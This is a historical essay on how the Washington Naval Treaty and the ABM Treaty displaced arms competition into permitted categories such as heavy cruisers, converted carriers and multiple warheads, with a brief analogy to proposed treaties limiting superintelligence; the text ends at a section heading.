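# How the Washington Naval Treaty and the ABM Treaty shifted arms competition, and what this suggests for limits on superintelligence

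## What it means for a treaty to displace an arms race

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 were agreements between rival powers to stop racing to build a particular kind of weapon. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the naval treaty, which limited battleships and other large warships. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited systems for intercepting incoming long-range missiles. On the same day, they signed the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers (the silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range missiles) for five years. The two 1972 agreements are together called SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them.

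Both treaties had large effects on the weapons they named. By Maurer and Maurer's count in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (2023), Britain, Japan and the United States agreed to scrap or cancel 66 of their largest warships. The ABM Treaty held each side to two defensive sites, later one, until the United States withdrew in 2002. But the rivals kept competing in ways the limits did not cover. The international relations scholar Hedley Bull wrote that the 1922 treaty "channelled competition into the field of cruisers, destroyers, and submarines" (quoted in Gray, *The Urge to Compete*, 1974). In 1973 James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, told President Nixon that SALT I had slowed the expansion of Soviet missile forces, but that the Soviets could still improve the missiles themselves and were testing three new intercontinental models (State Department, *Minutes of a Meeting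 of the National Security Council*).

Some researchers want a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) uses past arms control agreements as analogies for such a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks to both the Washington and ABM treaties for precedents, and notes that a cap on the computing power used in training would still leave developers free to improve their data and algorithms.

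### Categories and their edges

An arms treaty has to limit something both governments can recognise, because neither could tell whether the other had kept a promise to "compete less". *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a survey of historical cases by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded that arms control needs clear lines between what is permitted and what is forbidden, and that simple rules hold up better than ambiguous ones. It gives the example of the ban on permanently blinding lasers, which still allows armies to use "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily. CNAS credits the ban's success partly to this narrowness, which suggests that leaving a similar weapon legal can be part of why states accept a limit at all.

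A treaty's limits also depend on what the parties can verify. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. As *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts, the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Both countries went on testing underground for decades.

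Any arms limit leaves some weapons just outside it. The 1922 treaty defined a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. It capped carriers separately, but a navy could build any number of cruisers that stayed within 10,000 tons and 8 inches. Because a rival might build right up to those limits, a smaller cruiser began to look like a handicap, and the maximum became something like a standard. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but only those based on land. The United States meanwhile made rapid progress on cruise missiles launched from ships and aircraft, as Maurer (2018) points out in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*.

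How a treaty redirects an arms race depends largely on whether its limits are quantitative or qualitative. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament* defines quantitative limits as restrictions on the number of a weapon and qualitative limits as restrictions on its design. (A cap on total tonnage is also quantitative, while a cap on the tonnage of each ship is qualitative.) If a treaty caps only the number of missile launchers, the parties can put better missiles in them, and if it caps only the size of a cruiser, they can build more cruisers. Negotiators could impose both kinds of limit, but design is often much harder to observe than number. A critic of arms control illustrated this difficulty in a film opposing a new treaty, excerpted as *The United States and SALT* (1979), by comparing verifying the range of a cruise missile to photographing a parked car to find out how far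 it will go.

### How effort moves

Displacement is the movement of competitive effort from a weapon or activity that an agreement limits to one that it permits. (In naval writing, the word also means a ship's weight.) Effort includes money, shipyards, engineers and the attention of governments. A state that shifts its effort into a permitted category still complies with the agreement, unlike Japan and Germany when they cheated on naval limits between the wars.

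A treaty can shift effort in three ways. Effort can move into another category of weapon, as when navies that had stopped building battleships built cruisers. It can move into a feature the treaty does not count, as when the superpowers, with their launchers frozen, put several separately aimed warheads on each missile. It can also move into new programmes that a government approves to win consent for the treaty at home. The US defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would accept SALT I only if, among other things, the country paid for a new bomber and a new missile submarine, according to a critique from the time in NIPP (2022), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank.

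These problems call for different remedies. Better drafting could in principle have covered cruisers or extra warheads, but it would not remove the need to win over generals and senators, whose demands may cost more than the treaty saves.

Displacement is sometimes deliberate. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three aims that officials have brought to negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. Officials who seek advantage may want the rivalry to continue, and aim to use the agreement to shift it to areas that favor their own side, for example from the number of weapons to their quality.

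### Four questions to ask of a treaty

Anyone who claims that a treaty displaced an arms race owes answers to four questions:

1. What exactly did the treaty limit?
2. Where did the effort go?
3. Was the destination more dangerous than the limited weapon, or less?
4. What would the parties have built anyway?

Answering the first question mostly requires reading the treaty closely, including its tonnages and exemptions. The others are harder, and a hypothetical budget helps. Suppose a country spends 100 units a year on arms, 50 on battleships and 50 on everything else. A treaty then cuts its battleship spending to 10, which frees 40 units.

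| | Limited weapon | Permitted weapons | Total | Share of the freed 40 that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| Full displacement | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100% |
| Partial displacement | 10 | 70 | 80 | 50% |
| Real saving | 10 | 50 | 60 | 0% |

In all three outcomes the country complies fully, and an inspector who looked only at battleships could not tell them apart. The total can also exceed 100 if winning approval at home requires large enough concessions.

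Whether full displacement counts as failure depends on what the treaty was for. The governments of 1922 badly wanted to save money. Britain's economy had shrunk by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and the Japanese prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, told his parliament that the Washington Conference would let Japan "reduce military expenditures and have a little surplus for the future", as Maurer and Maurer report. The nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie later argued that arms control should concentrate on saving money, because a Soviet-American war was so unlikely anyway. On that view, the outcome in the row with 90 units of permitted weapons is a failure. Someone mainly concerned with preventing war could be content with the same outcome, provided the 40 units had gone into something safer.

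### Crisis stability

The usual test of "safer" for nuclear weapons is crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. The idea owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose each side's missiles could destroy the other's before launch. A government that thinks war is coming does better to fire first than to wait and lose its missiles. The other government can see this and has the same reason to hurry. Any precaution either side takes looks to the other like preparation for an attack. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and it could start a war that neither side wanted.

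*Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (Jervis 1991) describes the standard reasoning, which compares the payoff of striking first with the payoff of striking second. Suppose, for illustration, that continued peace is worth 0, being struck first is worth −100, and striking first is worth −60. If a government believes the enemy will attack with probability *p* if it waits, then waiting is worth −100*p*, and striking first is better once *p* exceeds 0.6. If the enemy's missiles become easy to destroy, the payoff of striking first might rise to −20. The threshold would then drop to 0.2, and a fairly mild scare could be enough to prompt a strike. If the enemy instead hides its missiles in submarines, the payoff might fall to −95, and the government would have to be nearly certain of an attack before striking first.

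Jervis objected that this reasoning leaves out how a state values peace. If striking first is again worth −60, but the government expects its position to decay so that peace is worth −40, the threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.33 without any change in the weapons. He also thought it hard to find even one inadvertent war, meaning one in which both sides would have gone back to the previous peace as soon as it began. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, defends the concept but concedes that the technical features of weapons are only part of crisis stability, which also depends on pressure, bad advice and misperception. Nobody has a good way to quantify those.

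Even with these reservations, the test shows why spending is a poor guide to danger. Missile defences can make a first strike more attractive, since they might stop the few missiles the other side has left to retaliate with, and this was a large part of the case for limiting them. But the Defense Department's official history describes new Soviet missiles, all within the SALT I limits, that combined heavy payloads with better accuracy and multiple warheads and threatened the American Minuteman missiles in their silos. The competition had moved from one weapon that rewards striking first towards another. This fits badly with the political scientist Samuel Huntington's view, reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), that qualitative arms races are safer than quantitative ones. Whether they are safer probably depends on which quality the rivals are improving.

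The concept fits the navies of the 1920s only loosely. For them, it makes more sense to ask whether a new class of ship soured relations between the powers, and whether it made an attack across an ocean easier. The negotiators of 1922 had the second question in mind. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that they paired limits on battleships with limits on fortified bases to favour the defender in the Pacific.

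### What would have happened anyway

The percentages in the table assume that spending on permitted weapons would have stayed at 50 without the treaty, which nobody can observe. If the country had already planned to raise it to 65 and then spent 70 under the treaty, only 5 of the freed 40 units moved, which is 12.5 per cent rather than 50. Comparing spending before and after the signing would then overstate the displacement caused by the treaty by a factor of four.

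Some of the American money that the ABM Treaty appeared to free was money that Congress was not going to approve anyway. In August 1969 the US Senate split 50–50 over funding the first phase of a missile defence system, and the vice president broke the tie. By that autumn, according to Maurer, Pentagon leaders had concluded that Congress would not pay for the full twelve-site system in the near future.

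A rival may also have hardly been reacting to the other side. Supporters sold the ABM Treaty to the Senate as a way to end further Soviet deployments of intercontinental missiles, but critics such as NIPP (2021) point out that American restraint has often met with no restraint in return. If they are right about the Soviet Union, the treaty did not do what its supporters said it would, but the Soviet build-up was not a case of displacement either, because a state that would have built the missiles anyway has not redirected any effort. Gray suspected in 1974 that SALT I had encouraged the race in technology, though he admitted that the data were still missing. He also insisted that states arm for many reasons at once, and cited a remark by Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, that each superpower was "running an arms race with itself".

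Dates are often the best available evidence of whether a treaty displaced an arms race. A treaty cannot have caused a weapon whose development began before anyone expected the treaty, though it may have led a country to build the weapon sooner or in larger numbers. The Soviet missiles that later threatened Minuteman therefore complicate a simple account of displacement. According to the Defense Department's history, several of them were already in development when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972.

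## Battleship limits and the race in heavy cruisers, 1922 to 1930

The race that the Washington treaty stopped began in 1916, when the US Congress authorised ten battleships, six battle cruisers (ships with a battleship's guns, but faster and more thinly armoured) and 140 smaller vessels. Shipyards put most of the big ships aside in 1917 and 1918 to build destroyers and merchant ships for the war against German submarines. In 1919 the General Board, the committee of admirals that advised the US Navy on policy, urged the government to finish the programme and then double it. Japan was planning an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers.

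*Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) gives the figures that worried the British government. In January 1919 Britain had 42 capital ships in service, the United States 16 and Japan 14. Estimates for 1923–24 gave Britain 30 and the United States 27, and the American ships would be newer and more heavily armed. In July 1919 President Wilson's envoy in Europe reported that Anglo-American relations were taking on "the same character as that of England and Germany before the war".

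Britain could not afford to repeat that race. Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, wanted to begin eight new capital ships within two years at a cost of £84 million, as much as the whole navy received in 1920–21. In March 1921 the government gave him £2.5 million to prepare for four. Lord Lee, the navy minister, gave the cabinet two reasons, one of which was that Britain needed something to bargain with at future talks on naval limits.

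The US Navy's General Board proposed that Britain and the United States keep building until each had a million tons of capital ships and Japan had 600,000, according to a lecture from Kansas State University. President Harding, under pressure from a disarmament campaign in the Senate, needed a far more drastic limit. On 12 November 1921 his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Conference by proposing that all three powers stop building at once, and he listed the ships each should scrap. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* quotes him as saying that the only adequate way out of the competition in building was "to end it now".

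The treaty of 6 February 1922 kept most of his plan. These are its terms for capital ships, from the text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922):

| | Ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | Eventual ceiling (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 5 |
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 3 |
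| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Britain started with more ships because many of them were older. For ten years from the day of Hughes's speech, nobody could lay down a new capital ship, apart from two that Britain could build at once and some replacements for France and Italy from 1927. After that, a navy could replace only ships that were at least twenty years old, and no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. A navy had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make a condemned ship useless for war, and eighteen months to finish scrapping it.

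These were real sacrifices. Hughes had offered to give up fifteen new American ships, on which the government had already spent $332 million, according to New Zealand's delegate (Salmond, 1922, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*). The final treaty let the navy finish only two of them as battleships. Japan had wanted seven tons for every ten of the American fleet, but it settled for six after Britain and the United States agreed not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific.

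### A ceiling on size and none on numbers

The treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers through its definition of a capital ship, which included any cruiser above 10,000 tons or with a gun above 8 inches. A navy that wanted a 12,000-ton cruiser would have had to count it against its battleship quota and, in most cases, wait until 1931 to begin building it. Two other articles set the same limits directly, one for tonnage and one for guns, but neither capped the number of cruisers.

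The Washington Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers and did not require any country to give up cruisers. Popular accounts sometimes reverse this. The National WWII Museum, for instance, counts heavy cruisers among the ships that the treaty reduced and carriers among those it left alone.

*The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, traces the limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns to the British Hawkins class. The Royal Navy laid down the first ship of that class in 1917. It displaced 9,750 tons and carried seven 7.5-inch guns. According to Hall, most cruisers in service at the end of the war displaced between 3,000 and 5,000 tons and had 6-inch guns. The negotiators had set the limits just above the largest modern cruiser afloat, at two to three times the size of an ordinary one.

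### Why the conference did not cap numbers

Hughes's plan, as The Spectator (1921) summarised it, would have limited smaller warships in proportion to the battle fleets. Beatty accepted the ratio only for battleships. He reasoned that a battle fleet has to match the enemy's, but that the number of cruisers Britain needed depended on the length of its trade routes and the size of its empire, whatever other navies had. The Admiralty wanted seventy cruisers, a figure the website Weapons and Warfare attributes to the advice of Admiral Jellicoe after he toured the empire in 1919–20.

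France was a second obstacle, because its delegates had accepted a small battle fleet and would not accept a small submarine fleet as well. Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* describes the argument in the committee meetings. Britain proposed abolishing submarines and found no support. Hughes then suggested that France keep its existing 31,500 tons of submarines. On 28 December the French replied that they could accept no limit below 90,000 tons for submarines and 350,000 tons for other auxiliary craft. (A newspaper held by the National Library of New Zealand gives the second figure as 330,000.) Balfour, who led the British delegation, answered that Britain would then accept no limit on ships that could deal with submarines. Churchill had already cabled him to insist on "absolute freedom" for vessels under about 10,000 tons if submarines were not abolished.

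The British had some reason for alarm. Salmond reports that an average of only nine or ten German submarines operating near Britain during the war had tied down at least three thousand anti-submarine craft. But this was a fairly weak argument about cruisers, because destroyers and small escorts had beaten the submarine. Hall's account suggests that the submarine was partly a convenient excuse. The Admiralty strongly opposed equality with the United States in cruisers anyway, and the French refusal spared the British delegates from having to say so. Even without that refusal, a cap on cruisers would probably have failed. A cap also seemed less urgent than it would a few years later, because the navies had more small warships left over from the war than they could man, and nobody was racing to build cruisers.

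A deeper difficulty, as Hall explains, was that equality gave much less reassurance in cruisers than in battleships. Two navies with equal battle fleets can each feel reasonably secure, since neither has to come out and fight. But during the war it had taken many cruisers to hunt down one raider, so a country that depends on shipping wants several times as many cruisers as its rival. Suppose each of two navies feels safe only with twice as many cruisers as the other. If the first has 20, the second wants 40, and the first then wants 80. No pair of numbers above zero satisfies both. By limiting battleships and leaving cruiser numbers open, the conference steered competition towards cruisers.

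### Building up to the limit

Cruisers had two main jobs: scouting and screening for the battle fleet, and attacking or protecting merchant ships. A small, cheap ship could do much of this work, but it was at a disadvantage against a larger cruiser. An 8-inch gun fired a 250-pound shell more than 14 miles, and a 6-inch gun fired a 100-pound shell about 10 miles, so a ship with the larger guns could in principle stay out of reach and keep hitting. A 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article described the 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser as a type "no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although its author saw little justification for it in the experience of the war. The author thought navies wanted these ships because they were the most powerful the rules allowed and because other navies had them.

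Hall's figures show the position in 1926 for the three largest navies:

| | All cruisers, built and building | Their tonnage | New 10,000-ton cruisers being built | Further ones authorised or projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 63 | 380,670 | 11 | 2 |
| United States | 40 | 334,560 | 2 | 6 |
| Japan | 43 | 289,701 | 6 | 4 |

Britain was well ahead. Between 1922 and 1927 it laid down thirteen cruisers of 10,000 tons and one of 8,300, all designed for 8-inch guns. Japan also built 8-inch cruisers of only 7,100 tons, so not every design reached the ceiling. France and Italy joined the race too, and by one Naval Institute estimate the world had about seventy "treaty cruisers", as sailors called them, built or on the way by 1931.

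The tonnage limit forced designers to trade off guns, armour and the heavy engines needed for high speed. The treaty excluded fuel from a ship's measured weight as a concession to the Americans, who needed long range in the Pacific and would otherwise have had to give up guns or protection to get it. Even so, eight 8-inch guns and a speed above 30 knots left little of the 10,000 tons for armour, which most navies gave up first. A June 1927 newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past explained the theory that a fast ship on a zigzag course was harder to torpedo, and that its big guns would keep destroyers and submarines at a distance. According to the student journal StMU Research Scholars, the American cruiser Pensacola carried ten 8-inch guns and could reach 32 knots, when no American battleship could exceed 21.

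The result was a ship that could do far more damage than it could withstand. The Naval Institute author thought that two treaty cruisers could not long survive contact with each other. Their advantage over smaller cruisers was also less than the weight of their shells suggests. A 6-inch gun fired two to three times as fast as an 8-inch gun, so if each ship had eight guns, the smaller would fire 1,600 to 2,400 pounds of shell in the time the larger fired 2,000. At long range this hardly mattered, since 6-inch shells could not reach the larger ship or could not penetrate it, but in a close fight the smaller ship might well win.

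British naval opinion soon turned against heavy cruisers. In March 1931, when Britain had fifteen of them, the Daily Telegraph reported that the Royal Navy would build no more (the report is preserved in Papers Past as *Hybrid Cruisers*). The newspaper called them a hybrid "born of political expediency" and compared them to the early battle cruisers, three of which blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

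### Geneva, 1927

President Coolidge wanted to extend the treaty's limits to cruisers before the government had to pay for more of them. Congress had authorised eight 10,000-ton cruisers in 1924. When he left the last three out of his budget, Congress put them back, and in February 1927 supporters of a big navy tried to add ten more. That month Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to a conference at Geneva. France and Italy declined, so only Britain, Japan and the United States took part in the negotiations, which opened on 20 June.

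The American plan extended the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and capped the total tonnage of each type. It proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for Britain and the United States, and each navy could divide its tonnage into ships as it pleased. The British plan started from numbers of ships. It applied the ratio only to 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, and would have limited later cruisers to smaller hulls and 6-inch guns, with each country's total depending on its needs.

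The Admiralty had calculated that it needed 25 cruisers for the fleet, at five for every three battleships, and 45 to protect trade. About 12 of the 45 would be refitting or refuelling at any time, leaving roughly one ship for every 2,500 miles of Britain's 80,000 miles of trade routes. The same method, which took account of the merchant shipping each country had at sea, gave the United States 47 cruisers and Japan 21. The Americans had come to Geneva for equality, but these figures gave them only about two cruisers for every three British ones.

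The two sides were far apart. Seventy cruisers within 300,000 tons would have averaged less than 4,300 tons each. On 5 July the American admiral Hilary Jones raised his limit to 400,000 tons, but claimed the right to twenty-five ships of 10,000 tons. If Britain had matched those, its other 45 cruisers would have had to share the remaining 150,000 tons, an average of about 3,300 each, roughly half the size Britain had in mind. The British figures implied a total of between 462,000 and 596,000 tons. Frank Kellogg, who had succeeded Hughes as secretary of state, told the British ambassador that accepting them would make his government a "laughing stock". The leader of the American delegation refused to discuss numbers of ships before agreeing a total tonnage, while his British counterpart refused to discuss tonnage until he had his seventy cruisers.

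Gun size was as hard to settle as tonnage. Britain argued that under a simple tonnage cap every navy would build the largest cruiser allowed, so costs would rise and numbers would fall. This was largely what had happened since 1922, though Britain itself had laid down the most 8-inch ships. The Americans had few bases overseas and wanted large ships with long range. They also had reason to distrust a 6-inch limit, because Britain had a vast merchant fleet and the Washington treaty let owners strengthen the decks of merchant ships in peacetime to take 6-inch guns. An 8-inch cruiser could easily outfight a converted liner, and the Naval Institute's author suspected that this explained some of the British dislike of 8-inch cruisers in other navies.

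Nevertheless, the delegates came close to a deal. In mid-July British and Japanese negotiators agreed on 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers together for Britain, plus an allowance for old ships, with twelve 8-inch cruisers for Britain and eight for Japan. The leaders of the British delegation liked the deal, their naval advisers accepted it, and the Americans seemed likely to agree. It failed in London, where Beatty told a cabinet committee that the Admiralty would not accept American equality in every class of ship. Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, also opposed concessions. The cabinet called its delegates home and sent them back with stiffer terms. As the Americans read it, Britain's next offer allowed Britain at least 426,000 tons of cruisers, more than it already had. The offer also limited new small cruisers to 6-inch guns, and the Americans rejected it.

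A final proposal would have let any party reopen the treaty if a rival's shipbuilding alarmed it. The cabinet rejected that too, and the conference ended on 4 August with no agreement. Lord Cecil, one of the two chief British delegates, resigned from the government in protest.

Hall blames the failure largely on poor preparation and on politicians who let their admirals set the terms. That seems right but incomplete. The July compromise came close to succeeding, but Britain wanted more cruisers than the low total the Americans wanted would allow. The Washington treaty had made this disagreement worse by attaching so much prestige to equality. Hall judges that Anglo-American relations reached their lowest point in 1927. Cruisers were less able than battleships to win command of an ocean, so in one sense the competition had moved to a less threatening weapon. It still did a good deal of damage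 to relations between two countries that had no serious reason to fight, and it lasted until the London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers.

### Would navies have built them anyway?

The Hawkins class is the best evidence against blaming the treaty, because its origins go back well before Washington. Military Wiki's *Heavy cruiser* describes a 1912 British proposal for an "Atlantic cruiser" of about 8,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns, prompted by a rumour that Germany was building commerce raiders. The rumour was false, but in 1915 the navy again wanted a long-range ship to protect trade, and the Hawkins class followed. According to Hall, the United States was already preparing to build ships of similar size when the war ended. He thinks cruisers designed to fight other cruisers were under the same pressure to grow as battleships had been.

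Britain and the United States also had reasons unrelated to the treaty for building cruisers. Raiders had caused havoc in the Indian and Pacific Oceans in 1914 and 1915, and Britain still had trade routes to defend. The United States had built no cruisers during the war and had to cover enormous distances in the Pacific with few places to refuel. A ship of 9,000 tons or more made some sense there, whatever other navies were doing. The two navies would surely have ordered some of the cruisers in the 1926 table anyway.

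According to the Naval Institute account, by contrast, the war had discredited the big armoured cruiser, which was too slow to catch a light cruiser and too weak to face a battle cruiser. Navies were therefore building fast ships with 6-inch guns and very large battle cruisers. The treaty then stopped the building of battle cruisers, which were the natural counter to a 10,000-ton cruiser, and only seven existed in the world by 1931. With so few battle cruisers to threaten it, a thinly armoured ship with 8-inch guns became a much better investment.

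These accounts are compatible. Navies were already moving toward large cruisers before 1922, so the treaty probably did not create the demand for them. It seems to have made them more valuable by restricting capital ships, and to have given every navy the same target. It is hard to see why so many separate design offices would otherwise have settled on exactly 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The limit may also have prevented a worse race, in which cruisers kept growing as capital ships had. Capital ships had gone from around 10,000 tons in the early years of the century to more than 40,000 by 1920.

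### How much competition ended and how much moved

Most of the fall in British naval spending came before the treaty. Hall gives the navy's net expenditure as £334 million in 1918–19. Parliament approved £157 million for 1919–20 and £84 million for 1920–21, and the estimates for 1921–22 were about the same. The end of the war and Treasury pressure had cut the budget by three-quarters before Hughes spoke.

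The treaty's main contribution was to prevent a new rise in naval spending. Beatty's eight ships would have cost £42 million a year for two years, equal to half the existing budget. The American navy already took 13 per cent of federal spending in 1921, and most of its new battle fleet was still unfinished. A Japanese navy paper written during the conference warned that if the talks failed, there would be a building competition "far keener than at present". Salmond thought the treaty's primary purpose was financial, and it achieved that purpose for capital ships.

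Tonnage allows a rough estimate of how much of this effort went into cruisers instead. Salmond put each of the four ships that Britain cancelled at nearly 50,000 tons, or about 200,000 tons in total. Subtracting 70,000 tons for the two smaller battleships that the treaty let Britain build leaves about 130,000. The Americans gave up thirteen new ships, and Salmond counted fourteen that Japan was building or was ready to build. The table assumes that the American and Japanese ships were no larger than the newest ships each country kept, so it understates their tonnage.

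| | Capital-ship tonnage given up | New large cruisers (tons) | Cruisers as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, if it would have built four ships | 130,000 | 138,300 | 106% |
| Britain, if it would have built Beatty's eight | 330,000 | 138,300 | 42% |
| United States | 424,000 | 80,000 | 19% |
| Japan | 473,000 | 100,000 | 21% |

The British figure counts cruisers laid down from 1922 to 1927. The American and Japanese figures count those under construction, authorised or projected in 1926. If Congress had won its ten extra cruisers in 1927, the American share would have risen to about 42 per cent.

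These shares are crude. They count every new cruiser as a result of the treaty, which overstates the shift to cruisers. They also assume that the three countries would have finished their battleships, but Harding's advisers could not count on Congress to pay for the American ones. If Congress would have refused, the treaty freed less effort than the table suggests, and a larger share of that effort moved to cruisers. A ton of cruiser may also have cost more or less than a ton of battleship.

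Still, the difference between the countries is large enough to be meaningful. In Britain, new cruisers took up much, and perhaps all, of the tonnage the treaty saved. In the United States and Japan, most of the battleship race had simply stopped, at least until 1927. The Naval Institute article complained that the treaty cruiser was forcing up naval costs "all along the line", since destroyers, for example, now had to be larger and faster to survive against it. That was probably true of the smaller ships. But the American navy was building much less in 1926, when it had two large cruisers under construction, than in 1921, when it had fifteen capital ships under construction.

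## Aircraft carriers: a capped category that grew in importance

The Washington treaty restricted aircraft carriers more tightly than cruisers. According to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States, no carrier could have a gun above 8 inches, and none could exceed 27,000 tons except for two larger ships that each navy could build under a special clause. The treaty also capped each navy's total carrier tonnage, but at levels far above what the navies had built. The table gives rounded figures in standard tons, the treaty's measure, which excludes fuel.

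| | Carriers built or under construction in February 1922 | Their tonnage | Ceiling | Capital ships converted later | Their tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | Argus, Furious, Eagle, Hermes | 70,400 | 135,000 | Courageous, Glorious | 45,000 |
| United States | Langley | 11,500 | 135,000 | Lexington, Saratoga | 66,000 |
| Japan | Hōshō | 7,500 | 81,000 | Akagi, Kaga | 53,800 |
| France | – | 0 | 60,000 | Béarn | 22,100 |
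| Italy | – | 0 | 60,000 | – | 0 |

The five navies' carrier ceilings add up to 471,000 tons, more than five times the tonnage they had built or begun, so the treaty left them ample room to build more carriers.

Britain had asked for the high ceiling because it wanted many carriers, as the naval historian Norman Friedman explains in Defense Media Network's *Aircraft Carrier Evolution*. The war had convinced the Royal Navy that a fleet needed many aircraft at sea. But each carrier could operate only a few, because crews slowed landings by stowing each plane in the hangar before the next one came in. The United States had no carriers in service yet, but it received the same 135,000 tons because the conference applied the battleship ratio to carriers too.

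Another clause classed all carriers existing or under construction in November 1921 as experimental, so a navy could replace them at any age instead of waiting twenty years. The treaty permitted this replacement only "within the total tonnage limit". That wording does not support the claim that experimental ships did not count towards the ceiling, which appears in *Sizing the Carriers* (Tangredi, 2021) and in *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), an article for the US Navy's history website.

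### Converting condemned ships

The special clause let each navy build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons within its ceiling, and convert capital ships for this purpose that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The Americans proposed the clause. According to Tangredi, their navy had already picked out two unfinished battle cruisers and expected them to displace about 33,000 tons as carriers, so the conference set the limit there. The negotiators had also based the cruiser limit on an existing ship.

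The two battle cruisers became Lexington and Saratoga, which entered service in 1927 and could exceed 31 knots. The clause was supposed to save money, but each ship cost $40 million instead of the estimated $21 million. To justify the ships' weight of about 36,000 tons each, the Americans cited a provision that let a navy add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines when it rebuilt an existing ship. That was a strained reading, since both ships were still being built, and the historian Emily Goldman, whom Tangredi cites, considers it a violation.

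Japan also chose two battle cruisers to convert, but the 1923 earthquake wrecked one before its launch, and the battleship Kaga took its place alongside Akagi. Britain rebuilt Courageous and Glorious, two fast, thinly armoured ships from the war. France finished the battleship Béarn as its only carrier, and Italy converted no ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Some Aspects Carrier and Cruiser Design* (1930) counted thirteen carriers in four navies and described only one, Britain's Hermes, as specially designed (Japan's Hōshō had a good claim to be a second). Seven were capital ships converted after the treaty. The article criticized navies for picking carriers for "considerations other than their fitness for that use".

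These conversions are a very literal case of displacement, because the same hulls moved from the limited category to the permitted one. Lexington and Saratoga made up about 16 per cent of the new capital-ship tonnage that the United States gave up, and Akagi and Kaga about 11 per cent of Japan's. Large cruisers absorbed roughly another 19 per cent in the United States and 21 per cent in Japan, so the two types together absorbed about a third of the abandoned tonnage in each country. This overstates the treaty's effect if either navy would have built large carriers anyway.

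### How to divide 69,000 tons

Lexington and Saratoga counted as 33,000 tons each against the US Navy's 135,000-ton carrier limit, leaving 69,000 tons. Admiral William Moffett, who ran the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, wanted to use all of it on five carriers of 13,800 tons, which he considered the smallest size with an acceptable flight deck. Designers also studied carriers of between 10,000 and 23,000 tons, in a series that includes a January 1925 drawing, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *10,000 Ton Treaty Displacement Airplane Carrier*. The navy could have built three carriers of the largest size with its remaining tonnage.

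Moffett's preference made sense under a cap on total tonnage. Tangredi reports a navy estimate that another 4,000 tons on a carrier made room for 15 more aircraft. On that estimate, a 23,000-ton ship would carry about 35 more than a 13,800-ton ship. If the smaller ship carried 70, five of them would carry 350 aircraft, while three of the larger ships, with the same total of 69,000 tons, would carry only about 315. The five small ships would carry more in total as long as each could carry more than about 52.

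The cruiser rules had pushed navies towards building the largest ships allowed. Under the carrier rules, a navy that built larger ships had to build fewer of them.

The navy built Ranger as the first of Moffett's five, but the ship was a disappointment. It cost about half as much as Lexington or Saratoga, but it was slower, had no underwater protection and at first could not carry torpedo bombers. It was soon too small for newer aircraft. In the Second World War the navy judged the Pacific too dangerous for Ranger and kept it in the Atlantic. Moffett had counted flight decks and aircraft, which were easy to compare on paper, but a carrier also had to survive damage and handle planes not yet designed. By 1931 he was arguing for larger ships. Designers were working on Yorktown, which was about 50 percent larger, before Ranger was finished.

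Tangredi gives Ranger and Wasp 18,000 tons each, and Yorktown and Enterprise 25,000 each. These are weights with full fuel, so they total 86,000 tons, well over the 69,000 available. In treaty tons, Ranger came to about 14,500, Yorktown and Enterprise to 19,800 each, and Wasp to 14,700, or 68,800 in all. The tonnage limit also explains why the navy built another small carrier after Ranger. Tangredi points out that the government had approved Wasp before Ranger's faults were clear, but in any case only about 14,900 tons were left for Wasp. Even that depended on removing Langley from the total, and the navy began turning Langley into a seaplane tender in 1936, the year it laid down Wasp.

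### Carriers too small to count

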